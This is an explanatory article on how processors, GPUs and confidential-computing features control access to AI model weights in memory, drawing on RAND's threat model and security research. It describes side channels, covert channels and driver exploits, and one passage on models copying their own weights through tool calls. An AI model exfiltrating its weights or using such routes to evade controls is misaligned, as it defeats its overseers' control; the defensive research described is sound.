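# Hardware access controls on AI model weights in memory

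## Where do model weights sit in memory, and who can reach them?

Hardware access controls on AI model weights are features of processors, accelerators (chips built for AI arithmetic, such as GPUs) and memory systems that determine which programs, devices and people can read or change the weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and the largest models have more than a trillion of them. An accelerator can run a model only while the weights are in memory it can access. Anyone who can read that memory can copy the model, and writing to it can change how the model behaves.

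A copy of the weights is worth stealing because a thief needs little else to use the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, names two further requirements: computing power to run the model, and its architecture, which is the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into. Running a model is cheap compared with training one. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with a reported $78 million to train GPT-4. The architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

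### From disk to chip

A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB in the 16-bit formats common for inference (running the model), because each weight occupies 2 bytes.

The model starts as a set of files on disk, called a checkpoint. A server's disks hold terabytes, enough for many such models, but they are the slowest tier. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) timed the start-up of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. One of the machines used had four solid-state drives that together delivered 25 GB/s. At that rate, reading 140 GB takes 5.6 seconds.

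The weights usually go next to host memory, the ordinary DRAM attached to the server's main processor. NVIDIA lists up to 1.5 TB of it for each of its current Vera processors, and Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives its speed as 1.2 TB/s. The link from host memory to the accelerator can be much slower than the memory at either end. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured about 185 GB/s into each accelerator on a rack of NVIDIA's previous generation. At that rate, the 70-billion-parameter model would transfer in roughly three quarters of a second.

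During use, the weights sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM in the same package as the accelerator's processor. NVIDIA's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Blackwell GPU Architecture* lists up to 180 GB of HBM for the B200 accelerator. The newer Rubin has 288 GB and a memory bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s. Our model therefore fits on one accelerator, and most of the remaining space holds intermediate results for the text in progress. Every pass through the model reads the weights from HBM again, and a full read takes a little over 7 milliseconds on a Rubin. Larger models need several accelerators. Zhu and colleagues spread DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, over four accelerators with 217 GB on each, so a thief with access to only one would get roughly a quarter of the model.

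The last tier is SRAM on the chip itself, which is very fast and very small. The B200 has 148 processing units, and *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) describes 256 KB of dedicated memory for matrix arithmetic in each. According to NVIDIA's guide, each unit also has 256 KB of combined cache and shared memory, and a 126 MB cache serves the whole chip. The total is about 200 MB, or 1/700 of the model, so the chip has to load the weights in small tiles, multiply, and overwrite them with the next ones. Some designs do keep whole models in SRAM by spreading them across many chips. NVIDIA's Groq 3 has about 500 MB, so 140 GB would need 280 chips.

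On NVIDIA's GB200, a program can use one set of addresses for both host memory and HBM, while runtime software moves the data between them. In *Understanding NVIDIA Grace-Blackwell Unified Memory Through Placement-Controlled Microbenchmarks*, Graddon, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2026) found that the accelerator reached 3,963 GB/s from its own HBM but 304 GB/s from host memory. They also describe how the runtime evicts data from HBM when HBM runs short of space. An owner whose security plan assumes that the weights stay in HBM therefore has to control where the weights are placed as well as who can access them. On small machines such as NVIDIA's GB10, the distinction disappears because the processor and accelerator share a single pool of DRAM.

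### The copies that stay behind

After the model has started serving, the checkpoint is still on disk, and a second full copy often remains in host memory because Linux keeps recently read files in spare DRAM, called the page cache, until it needs the space. Kabakibo and colleagues read the checkpoint from this cache in most of their runs, and had to flush it between runs to time the drives. *UMLoad* (2026), a study of model loading on machines with shared memory, describes how the loader maps the weight files into its address space and each access pulls file contents into the page cache. The accelerator's copy then comes from the cache, either directly or through a staging buffer.

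Staging buffers are smaller and shorter-lived. *InstantInfer* (2026), a system for fast start-up, sets aside 4 GB on the host and 4 GB on the accelerator to load one 30-billion-weight model, and frees both when loading ends. Freeing memory only makes it available for reuse. The operating system and the driver determine whether it is erased first.

Commercial pressure to start models quickly tends to increase the number of copies of their weights. Cloud services that start and stop models on demand keep them close to the accelerators between uses, and *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) describes two such systems. ServerlessLLM stores checkpoints in several tiers on every server, and DeepServe loads models into host memory ahead of predicted requests. A model can thus be in the DRAM of a machine that is not yet serving it. The FlashBoot loader of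 Zhu and colleagues writes an additional disk image with the weights in the exact order they will have in HBM, along with an index of each block's name, position, shape and number format. Together, the image and index are as useful to a thief as the original checkpoint. A background process then stages the image in host memory before the serving program needs it.

Kabakibo and colleagues compared three ways of loading weights, and the fastest, CoreWeave's Tensorizer, sends them to the accelerator without staging them in host memory, so fast loading does not always require another copy. Strong protection for HBM does little good if the same 140 GB of weights is readable in a file cache. RAND's list of attack methods includes additional, less secure copies of sensitive data, and RAND advises keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems.

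### What training adds

Training needs several times more memory, because the program must track how each weight is changing. The usual estimate of 16 bytes per weight goes back to *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on dividing this memory load among accelerators. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) itemises it as follows.

| In memory during training | Bytes per weight | For 70 billion weights | Enough to rebuild the model? |
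|---|---|---|---|
| Working weights, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB | Yes |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB | No |
| Master copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB | Yes |
| Two optimizer values, 32-bit | 8 | 560 GB | No |
| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB | |

A gradient measures how the model's error would respond to a small change in one weight. The optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, keeps a running average of each gradient and another of its square. These averages don't contain the weights, so on their own they are of little use to a thief. But each update can be calculated from the averages and a few settings, so someone with one complete early copy of the weights and continuous access to the averages could, in principle, keep the copy current.

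The master copy exists because repeated small updates would be lost in 16-bit rounding. *GoCkpt* (2025) describes it as a full replica of the model's parameters, and rounding it gives the working weights. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), training with 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic conventionally keeps three copies of the weights, each at a different precision. An 8-bit copy of our model would still run, and at 70 GB it would be half as much data to smuggle out as the 16-bit copy.

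The 1.12 TB figure is a convention, and engineers have been reducing it with methods that still keep the weights in memory. *MegaTrain* (2026) leaves out the master copy and uses 12 bytes per weight, or 840 GB. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compresses the total to 7 bytes per weight, or to 5 if the program discards each gradient immediately after use, which would bring the 70-billion-weight model down to 350 GB.

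Splitting the load across machines changes the thief's task more. The first stage of *ZeRO* divides the master copy and optimizer values among accelerators but gives each one a full set of working weights and gradients. With 64 accelerators, each would hold about 293 GB for our model, including all 140 GB of working weights, so a thief would need to reach only one. Large training runs divide the working weights as well, partly because 293 GB is slightly more than a Rubin's HBM can hold.

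### Who might try

The current threat model for weights comes largely from the RAND report, by Sella Nevo and five co-authors. It describes 38 attack vectors in nine categories, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in, and defines five security levels by the attackers a system can probably stop. SL1 stops amateurs, SL2 professional opportunists, SL3 crime syndicates and insiders, SL4 most standard operations of the leading state hacking groups, and SL5 most top-priority operations of the few most capable states. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. In the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (March 2026), Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues set out requirements for SL5 as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security staff from AI labs, government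 specialists and datacentre operators. The task force wants labs to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

### The routes into accelerator memory

The serving program has the most direct access to the weights, because it must read them to run the model. Like other programs, it uses virtual addresses, which a page table translates into physical ones. For each page, a fixed-size block of addresses, the table lists the corresponding physical memory and what the program may do there, such as read but not write. Accelerators have their own page tables, which driver software normally fills in, and the hardware applies them to each access.

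A co-tenant is another customer or workload on the same chip, server, network or accelerator fabric. Its page tables should contain no entry for the weights, so it has to exploit a flaw or someone's mistake to reach them. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) gives the example of a co-tenant that reaches memory over a shared management network because an operator opened that memory to remote access without properly separating the tenants.

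The host administrator is harder to shut out, because they control the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that divides one server among several virtual machines. This software fills in the page tables, so page tables offer little protection against the administrator, who can also read the disk and the file cache. In a rented datacentre, the administrator works for the cloud company, but the weights belong to its customer.

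The trusted execution environment (TEE) is a response to this problem. It is a region of a machine that the hardware isolates from the rest of the system. The operating system and the hypervisor can start it, stop it or deny it resources, but they are not supposed to be able to read or alter its contents. Processor makers introduced TEEs for main processors, and NVIDIA has extended the idea to accelerators under the name confidential computing.

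Before trusting a trusted execution environment (TEE) on someone else's machine with weights, a customer needs evidence that the TEE is genuine, which attestation provides. The chip computes a fingerprint of the firmware and software it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with the expected one, and only then releases the key that decrypts the weights. Attestation establishes which software is running, but that software may still have bugs.

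A protection's trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. Designers try to keep it small because a flaw anywhere in it can defeat the protection. On an ordinary server, the base includes the host's operating system and hypervisor. Jain and colleagues note that NVIDIA's confidential computing removes the hypervisor and the cloud provider from the base. The accelerator, its firmware and the serving program remain in it.

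Other devices can also reach the weights. Network cards, disks and accelerators use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write memory without the host processor handling each transfer. Model loading depends on DMA, since the accelerator's copy engine uses it to fetch the weights from host memory. Without restrictions, a malicious or faulty device could read all of host memory. The IOMMU, a hardware unit between the devices and host memory, prevents this. It holds a set of address translations for each device, much as a page table does for a program, and blocks any transfer outside them.

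The IOMMU is designed to protect host memory. Accelerators in a rack can also reach one another's HBM over a fabric such as NVLink, and that traffic does not pass through the IOMMU. Zhu and colleagues use this connection to copy weights legitimately. One machine exports a 64-byte handle, and another uses it to map the first machine's weights in about 10 milliseconds, subject to a check by NVIDIA's memory-sharing service. Jain and colleagues count another tenant's accelerator on the same fabric as a distinct attacker.

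A person with physical access can put a probe on the wires. Jain and colleagues cite an attack called Hermes, which losslessly reconstructed neural networks using only the traffic between host and accelerator. They also point out that even under NVIDIA's confidential computing, the weights are unencrypted in HBM, protected by access checks that a probe on the memory would bypass.

Jain and colleagues argue that someone who obtains raw bytes in one of these ways can work out where layers begin and what shape they have, even without the page tables or the program's own records. This is possible because serving programs lay the weights out in large continuous stretches and read them in the same order on every pass. Their own product is a scheme for scrambling that layout, so they have some reason to stress how revealing it is. But RAND had already suggested that the structure of the weights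 might reveal the architecture, and a thief has even less to work out when the model's architecture is public.

The model itself has no direct access to memory. It produces text, and a surrounding program may carry out some of that text as commands, or tool calls. The model can therefore reach whatever those commands can reach. If the account that runs them has permission to read the checkpoint, an ordinary file copy is enough to take the weights, and neither a page table nor a TEE will stop it. Thiergart and colleagues treat models that may try to copy themselves out, or to sabotage research, as a distinct kind of insider threat. Their draft has no measures specifically for this threat yet, on the grounds that these would largely overlap with defences against states, but it does place experiments run by AI models outside the enclaves that hold the most sensitive weights.

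### Reading and writing

Most of this concerns theft, which requires only reading the weights. RAND deliberately limited its report to theft and excluded integrity, the protection of the model against alteration. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* later widened the aim to include malicious modification and sabotage, such as a foreign state planting a backdoor in peacetime for use in a war. The SL5 draft covers confidentiality, integrity and availability.

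Theft and sabotage leave different traces. A thief has to move 140 GB out of the building. RAND counts the size of the weights as an advantage for the defender, and the SL5 draft builds on it with a physical limit on outbound bandwidth. A saboteur doesn't need to take any data out and may only need to change a small number of weights, after which the model can still answer most questions as before.

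Permissions can control reading and writing separately. Write protection should be easy to apply to a model in service, because its weights do not change between loading and shutdown. The owner could forbid all writes in that period without disrupting the model. During training, however, the program has to rewrite the weights at every step.

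## How does memory hardware refuse a read or a write?

Any refusal has to come from hardware between the program and the memory chips, because the chips cannot distinguish one program's requests from another's. On an NVIDIA GPU, this hardware is the memory management unit, which looks up each request in the page table of the program that made it. If the table has no entry that allows the request, the request fails.

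### One load, step by step

Suppose the serving program executes an instruction to load some weights for a matrix multiplication. The instruction supplies a virtual address, which has 57 bits on NVIDIA's Hopper and later GPUs. *gpu* (Fernandes, 2026), a set of patches for a new Linux driver, describes how the GPU divides this address.

The memory unit first looks in the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small cache of recent translations. If the translation isn't there, the unit works through the page table, which is really a tree of smaller tables:

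1. The unit starts at the top table of the running program's tree. The highest bit of the address selects one of two entries, which gives the physical address of a table one level down.
2. The next nine bits select an entry in that table, which leads to another table. The unit does this twice more, using nine bits each time.
3. The next eight bits select one of 256 entries, each covering 2 MB of addresses.
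4. If the weights are in a 2 MB page, this entry holds the page's location and permissions. If they are in smaller pages, it leads to a final table with one entry per page.
5. The unit checks the permissions, uses the remaining bits as the position within the page, and sends the physical address on to the cache and HBM.

The driver needs to inspect page tables too, so Fernandes wrote a software version of this walk. The walk can end at a valid entry, an entry marked invalid, or a missing table. Only a valid entry gives the load a physical address to read from.

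The tables are tiny compared with the memory they protect. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *GPUBreach* that NVIDIA's driver puts ordinary allocations in 2 MB pages, each of which needs 16 bytes of table on the Ampere GPU they studied. A 140 GB model fills about 67,000 such pages, so roughly 1 MB of table entries controls access to the whole model.

### Inside a page-table entry

From Hopper onwards, an entry for a small page has 64 bits. These are the fields that matter for access:

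| Field | Bits | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 0 | If this is 0, the page is not mapped |
| Aperture | 1–2 | Selects this GPU's memory, another GPU's memory or host memory |
| Read-only | 5 | Writes fault |
| Atomics disabled | 6 | Combined read-and-update operations fault |
| Privileged | 7 | Requests from ordinary programs fault |
| Page-frame number | 12–51 | Gives the physical location of the page |
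| Peer ID | 61–63 | Identifies the other GPU, if the aperture selects one |

NVIDIA's *Pascal MMU Format Changes* describes the same read-only and privileged bits in a layout from several generations earlier, which had 49-bit addresses and five levels of page tables. Fernandes gives a similar format for the Turing, Ampere and Ada generations. That format also had an encryption bit, which NVIDIA's Pascal document says not to use and which Hopper's format omits.

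The aperture bits let a program use the same load instruction for weights in HBM and in host DRAM. A request for host memory leaves the GPU, and the IOMMU may then check it as well.

The GPU keeps programs apart by giving each one its own tree of page tables, rather than by recording each page's owner in a field. If a program's tree has no entry for the weights, the program cannot load them from any address.

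### The same weights in three programs

Programmers can control these mappings directly. NVIDIA's *Virtual Memory Management*, a chapter of its CUDA programming guide, describes how a program can allocate physical memory without giving it a virtual address. A loader could allocate 140 GB this way, and no program could read that memory yet. The loader would then reserve a range of virtual addresses, map the memory to them, request read and write access, and copy the weights in.

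To share the weights, the loader exports a handle, which identifies the allocation, and passes it to the serving program. The serving program imports the handle and maps the same physical memory at its own addresses, requesting read-only access. The loader can therefore write to the weights while the serving program can only read them, even though both use the same copy. A third program on the same GPU without the handle has no mapping to the weights, so it cannot access them.

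CUDA has a flag for making GPU memory read-only. A developer's sample code in *Introducing Low-Level GPU Virtual Memory Management*, on the NVIDIA Developer Forums, is meant to give read-write access to the GPU that holds the memory and read-only access to any other GPU. The sample doesn't show that every GPU and driver enforces the flag, so an owner who relies on it should attempt a write and check that it faults.

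Read-only mapping catches a bug that writes to the wrong address, but it is less effective against attackers. The program that imports the handle sets its own access rights, so an attacker who has taken over the serving program could ask the driver for write access. None of the bits lets a program use the weights without being able to copy them, because the memory unit handles a load the same way whether the program then multiplies the value or saves it.

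### Who writes the table

Whoever can edit the page tables can change which reads and writes the hardware refuses. On an ordinary GPU, the host driver can edit them, and it runs with the full privileges of the host's operating system. As Lin and colleagues describe, the driver stores the page tables in the GPU's own memory, the same DRAM that holds the weights.

An administrator who controls the driver can add a page table entry that maps the weights into their own program. Replacing the driver isn't difficult for someone with administrator rights. For their research, Lin and colleagues replaced it with a patched version of NVIDIA's open-source driver that printed the location of every page table.

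The driver can also bypass the page tables. *PRAMIN aperture mechanism*, a page of the Linux driver documentation, describes a 1 MB window through which the host processor reaches GPU memory without using the GPU's memory unit. The driver needs this window to write the first page tables, because no tables exist yet to translate its addresses. But the driver can move the window to any part of GPU memory, and about 134,000 positions would cover a 140 GB model. The description is current as of the Ampere generation and may not hold for later ones.

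Confidential computing is meant to exclude the host driver. When the tables are kept in DRAM, an attacker may also be able to corrupt an entry by flipping bits, without using the driver.

Other checks differ in what controls the permissions. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) splits one GPU into isolated parts. *sNPU* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design for neural processing units (NPUs), the small AI accelerators built into phone chips.

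| Check | Where it sits | Who sets the permissions | Where they are stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory unit | Between the GPU's cores and memory | Host driver | GPU memory |
| IOMMU | Between devices and host memory | Host operating system or hypervisor | Host memory |
| MIG | In the GPU's cache and memory system | Host administrator, through the driver | GPU configuration |
| sNPU | Inside the NPU | A small trusted program on the main processor | Registers and tag bits on the chip |

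### What the IOMMU can and cannot stop

The IOMMU guards host memory but not HBM, and it has to leave some host memory pages open to the GPU because the GPU and its driver communicate through shared buffers. Once Lin and colleagues controlled a GPU, they used it to alter data in these buffers. The driver trusted this data, and the corrupted values caused it to write to other parts of the operating system's memory. This gave them a root shell, and with it full control of the host, even though the IOMMU was on. The IOMMU was supposed to allow the GPU's writes, and it doesn't check the driver's writes because the driver runs on the host processor. An attacker with a root shell can also read any unencrypted checkpoint on the server's disk.

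Checking each transfer also takes time. An IOMMU keeps recent translations in a small cache and has to look in its tables when the cache doesn't have the one it needs. On the simulated NPU that Feng and colleagues tested, this reduced performance by nearly 10% when the cache had room for 32 translations and by up to nearly 20% when it had room for four. NPU designers therefore have a reason to look for a faster method.

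### Splitting one GPU between tenants

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), introduced with the A100 in 2020, divides a GPU into as many as seven instances and isolates them mainly through separate hardware. Each instance has its own processing units, memory controllers, DRAM channels and slices of the L2 cache, which otherwise serves the whole chip. Ordinary reads and writes in one instance should have no route to another's memory.

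Splitting a GPU with MIG leaves each instance with only part of the memory. An 80 GB H100 split seven ways has roughly 10 GB per instance, enough for about 5 billion 16-bit weights. MIG is therefore relevant to small models, and a 140 GB model would not fit in any instance.

Tenants with separate memory may still be exposed to side channels, which are leaks through timing, contention or other physical effects. In *Veiled Pathways*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found several between MIG instances, in parts of the GPU outside its compute cores. Jin, Guo and Zhang attacked part of the checking hardware itself, the TLBs of NVIDIA GPUs shared by several virtual machines, and obtained information from one virtual machine while running in another.

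*Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine et al., USENIX Security 2026) tested the L2 cache partitioning in the second version of MIG, which NVIDIA had documented as a basis for confidential computing, with cache side channels mitigated. The researchers created two instances on an H100 and ran a trivial counting program under NVIDIA's profiler in one and a variety of workloads in the other. If the partitioning were complete, the counting program's cache activity would stay the same regardless of what ran in the other instance.

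Ordinary loads and stores in one instance did not change the profiler's count of cache requests in a neighbouring instance, and they never evicted data from the neighbour's cache. However, when the first instance launched a kernel (a short GPU program), the profiler recorded tens of thousands of additional requests. Almost all were memory barriers, which make earlier memory operations finish before later ones begin. A barrier from one instance took effect in the cache of every instance on the chip.

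A cloud customer would not normally have access to the profiler, so Gu and colleagues looked for an effect that anyone could time. They found a load instruction that ran about 0.7% slower when the neighbour was launching kernels, and its timing was consistent enough to make the difference detectable. Running a language model involves many launches (19,000 in a single run of GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights), and their timing depends on the model.

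The researchers recorded this rhythm for 20 open models and trained a classifier to identify the model from the recordings. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false identifications, was 94.28%, compared with about 5% for guessing. For GPT-Neo outputs of 30 to 100 tokens, they could also determine the exact token count 97.4% of the time. That result depends on the victim handling one request at a time, which is plausible on a small instance but not on a busy commercial service.

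The attack did not reveal any weights. Identifying a public model is easier than learning something about a secret one, because the attacker needs recordings of each candidate in advance. The side channel worked on the H200 but failed on two Ampere GPUs, where launching a kernel does not trigger barriers. The researchers could not test MIG with confidential computing because NVIDIA had not released the driver for it.

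The same effect can serve as a covert channel, in which a program inside one instance deliberately signals to a program in another. Gu and colleagues reached 1.57 kilobits per second. At that rate, sending 10 GB of weights would take more than a year and a half, but sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about a sixth of a second. For an owner who keeps weights encrypted, protecting the key from this channel is therefore more urgent than protecting the weights.

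Gu and colleagues reported the attack to NVIDIA in June 2025. NVIDIA asked for a three-month embargo and gave no details of any fix for Hopper. It said the newer Blackwell generation has stronger isolation that weakens the signal. AMD's MI300X has a similar partitioning feature, which the researchers had not tested. AMD looked into the attack on its own GPUs and planned to publish a notice advising customers to follow existing best practices against side channels.

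### Weights in on-chip memory

Page tables can't protect the weights an NPU is using, because those weights are in a scratchpad, a block of on-chip SRAM that programs address by line number and not through the addresses in a page table. Feng and colleagues cite a vulnerability called LeftoverLocals as evidence that this gap matters. It let a program on GPUs from several makers, including Apple, AMD and Qualcomm, read what an earlier program had left in local memory. A demonstration used it to listen in on another user's conversation with a language model.

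One remedy is to clear the scratchpad whenever the NPU switches tasks, but the NPU then has to save the interrupted task's data and restore it later. In Feng and colleagues' tests, this slowed models by about 25% when the NPU could switch after every tile, the small block of data it processes at one time. Switching less often reduced the slowdown but left urgent tasks waiting. Clearing also doesn't protect tasks that use the scratchpad at the same time.

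The sNPU design adds an ID bit to every scratchpad line and every NPU core, set to 1 for secure and 0 for non-secure. A core can read a line in its own private scratchpad only if their ID bits match. It can overwrite any line there, but the line then takes on the core's ID. A non-secure task can therefore destroy a secure task's weights but cannot read them. It also cannot cause the secure task to use altered weights, because the overwritten lines are marked non-secure and the secure task cannot read them. In a scratchpad shared by several cores, non-secure cores can neither read nor write secure lines.

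For main memory, sNPU replaces the IOMMU with a few registers inside the NPU. Some translate addresses, and others record which memory ranges the NPU may access and how. A few registers are enough because an NPU fetches its data in large continuous blocks, and a single register can cover a whole block. The NPU checks each DMA request once, whereas an IOMMU checks every 64-byte packet. sNPU needed about 5% as many address translations as an IOMMU.

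Feng and colleagues measured almost no slowdown from these checks, and the ID bits added about 1% to the memory resources of their prototype. Only the trusted monitor program can set the registers and ID bits for secure tasks, so even a malicious NPU driver cannot access the weights. This is the main security advantage over an ordinary GPU. The monitor has 12,854 lines of code, compared with 631,063 for the driver of NVDLA, an open-source NPU design.

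The design covers less than a datacentre would need. It excludes side channels and physical attacks. Its single ID bit separates secure tasks from non-secure ones but does not separate two secure tasks with different owners, so the monitor has to do that in software unless the chip has more ID bits. The researchers tested the design on six small models, the newest of which was BERT from 2018, with memory running at 16 GB/s. Rubin's HBM is 1,200 times faster, and nobody has shown that the checks would still add no overhead at that speed.

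## How does confidential computing keep the host out of accelerator memory?

In NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, introduced with the Hopper generation, the driver that writes the GPU's page tables runs in a confidential virtual machine (VM) rather than under the host's control. The host cannot read the VM's memory, and the GPU blocks the host from accessing GPU memory directly.

The main processor provides the confidential VM, using Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). It encrypts each VM's memory with a separate key that the hypervisor never has. NVIDIA's confidential mode requires such a VM.

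NVIDIA has published only outlines of the rest. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs much of it using a single H100 GPU. (The MIG study above is a different paper whose first author is also named Gu.) The researchers added logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers and swapped in a modified cryptography library to see when the closed-source software used it.

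### Starting the GPU

The GPU's firmware enforces the later protections, so the GPU must first check that the host has not replaced that firmware. A small on-chip processor, the Foundation Security Processor, boots first. The driver then places firmware for the GPU's main control processor in unprotected host memory, where the host could tamper with it. The Foundation Security Processor copies the first part of this firmware into the GPU and runs it only if it has a valid NVIDIA signature. That part then checks the rest the same way.

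Another processor, SEC2, starts last. It appears to set up the compute protected region, the large part of GPU memory that will hold the weights, and to switch the GPU into confidential mode. NVIDIA's patents describe SEC2 doing both jobs, but an NVIDIA conference talk attributed the mode switch to the Foundation Security Processor. Gu and colleagues could not tell from outside the chip which account is right. The answer matters little to the owner of the weights, because both processors are in the trusted computing base.

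The driver and the control processor next agree on a shared secret and derive 44 encryption and signing keys from it. The eight copy engines, which move bulk data, use 32 of these keys. Each engine has four keys, two for ordinary programs and two for the driver, with one in each pair for each direction of transfer.

In confidential mode, a firewall on the PCIe link between host and GPU hides most of the GPU's control registers. To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues read the H100's entire 16 MB register space from the host, four bytes at a time. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. In confidential mode the share fell to 0.02%, or 1,042 locations, and almost all the rest returned zero. NVIDIA has not published what those registers do, and the researchers called on the company to explain why the host needs them.

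The firewall also blocks the host from the protected region, so the host cannot access the weights directly. The researchers describe this block but do not report a comparable scan of it.

### Checking the machine and releasing the key

The owner needs attestation before sending a key, because the host can change the GPU's settings and could leave confidential mode off.

Each GPU has a secret key fused into it during manufacture. At boot, the GPU combines this key with fingerprints of its firmware to derive another key, which it uses to sign attestation reports. Software in the VM then checks the GPU:

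1. It collects five certificates linking the signing key to NVIDIA. It replaces the last one with its own copy, in case a compromised driver supplied a false one.
2. It asks NVIDIA whether any of the certificates have been revoked.
3. It requests a signed report from the GPU, containing 64 records with fingerprints of firmware and settings.
4. It compares them with the values NVIDIA publishes for that driver and firmware version.

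If everything matches, the user can mark the GPU as ready for work.

The owner needs to verify both the GPU and the VM, because the host could attach a genuine GPU to a fake VM and receive the key. The processor therefore signs a separate report on the VM. NVIDIA runs a service that verifies the two together, and describes this as typically a one-time step at start-up that doesn't affect the speed of later requests.

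Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to send the VM the key that decrypts the model weights. The VM opens a secure connection to a key service and sends an attestation report containing a newly generated public key. The service checks the report, encrypts the decryption key with that public key and sends it back. The host relays these messages, but only the VM has the private key needed to decrypt the reply.

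The key service also needs protection. If it runs in the owner's cloud account, anyone who takes over the administrator's login can edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without attacking the GPU. Running it on the owner's own machine removes that risk, but the owner then has to build a secure key service and check attestation reports correctly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider putting the service inside the trusted environment that runs the model, so the key never leaves it. They read RAND's SL4 and SL5 requirements as effectively calling for this. This design is harder to build, partly because some of these environments have no permanent storage for a key.

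The owner also has to know that the attested program came from source code they have reviewed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds, in which each party compiles the source independently and compares the result with the program in use. Otherwise, whoever controls the build could add code that leaks the weights, and the attestation report would still match.

The Weight Custody Manifest, released in September 2026 by the confidential computing company OPAQUE, is an attempt to standardise key release for developers whose customers want to run a model on their own infrastructure. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a workload obtains the key. The workload first asks a key broker for a single-use challenge. The processor's attestation covers this challenge, a fingerprint of the workload and a key for the reply. The GPU's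 attestation does too, if the developer requires it. Because each challenge is single-use, an attacker can't reuse an attestation from an earlier launch. The broker releases the key only if the signatures are valid and current and the machine meets the developer's conditions.

The developer can also withdraw access later by refusing to release more keys. This would stop new launches, but it would not by itself remove weights that a running machine had already decrypted.

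OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers, but the public demonstration runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests check the protocol's logic but skip the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence, so a developer would still have to test the hardware they plan to use. The scheme also cannot detect a report forged with a key extracted from a genuine chip.

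### Moving the weights into the GPU

Once the VM has the key, it decrypts the weights in its private memory and encrypts them again for the GPU. The GPU cannot read the VM's private memory, and the VM cannot write directly to the protected region, so they exchange data through a staging buffer in ordinary host memory, which the host can read and alter.

For each piece of the weights, the transfer should work like this:

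1. The VM encrypts the piece with a copy engine's key and puts it in the staging buffer.
2. The copy engine fetches it over PCIe by DMA.
3. The engine decrypts it and checks an authentication tag, which fails if the host has changed anything.
4. If the check passes, the engine writes the decrypted weights to the protected region.

Both sides also update a counter that is part of the encryption. If the host replaces a new piece of data with an old one, the counter won't match and the tag check will fail.

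Gu and colleagues could not trace the weights themselves along this path, because programs load them through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, whose relevant parts are closed-source. They saw CUDA obtain the copy engines' keys and inferred the rest.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) copied 8.25 GiB from a B200 GPU to its VM and counted 17,505 calls to a decryption function, which together processed 8.44 GiB. The GPU was evidently encrypting the bulk data it sent. Weights travel in the opposite direction, from the VM to the GPU, but NVIDIA probably encrypts those transfers too.

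The GPU also restricts what programs can do with the weights after loading. Once a compute engine has accessed the protected region, any access it makes outside that region causes a fault. A GPU program that reads the weights therefore cannot write them to a buffer the host can read. A copy engine can move them out, but it encrypts them first. The VM also has the key, so software inside the VM could still copy the weights out and decrypt them.

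Page-table updates also go through the staging buffer. The driver encrypts each update, and the GPU decrypts it in the protected region before applying it. The host can delay or block an update, but it cannot read one or insert its own.

When the driver frees memory, SEC2 overwrites it with zeros. A GPU reset deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the host can access it again.

### What the host can still observe

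Gu and colleagues identified six kinds of traffic between the VM and the GPU and looked for anything a malicious host could read or change.

| Traffic | Protection | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands to the control processor | Encrypted contents | Message headers and queue positions, which the host can also change |
| Driver memory transfers | Encrypted | Timing, which may reveal the size of a transfer |
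| Memory-fault reports | Encrypted | A pointer that moves with each new fault |
| Memory management, including page tables | Encrypted, after a signed set-up stage | Queue positions and completion signals during set-up |
| Memory erasure | Signed commands | The commands, and completion signals that the host can change |
| CUDA work, including loading weights | Unknown | Unknown |

The control processor's command queue has the most serious weakness. The host cannot decrypt or forge a command, but it can change the markers showing which command comes next, which lets it repeat, reorder or skip commands. The queue is also easy to find because the table of its memory addresses begins with the table's own address, so an attacker can search for a page whose first entry is the page's own address.

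Changing the erasure signals might lead the driver to treat memory as erased before it is, although the researchers did not demonstrate this. They reported all the problems to NVIDIA. None of the problems exposed any weights, but the path that carries the weights was the one the researchers could examine least.

### Is the HBM itself encrypted?

On Hopper, the weights are almost certainly unencrypted in HBM, and only access controls protect them there. Gu and colleagues state that the GPU can process code and data only if they are in plaintext in its memory, though they did not test this. Jain and colleagues take the same view.

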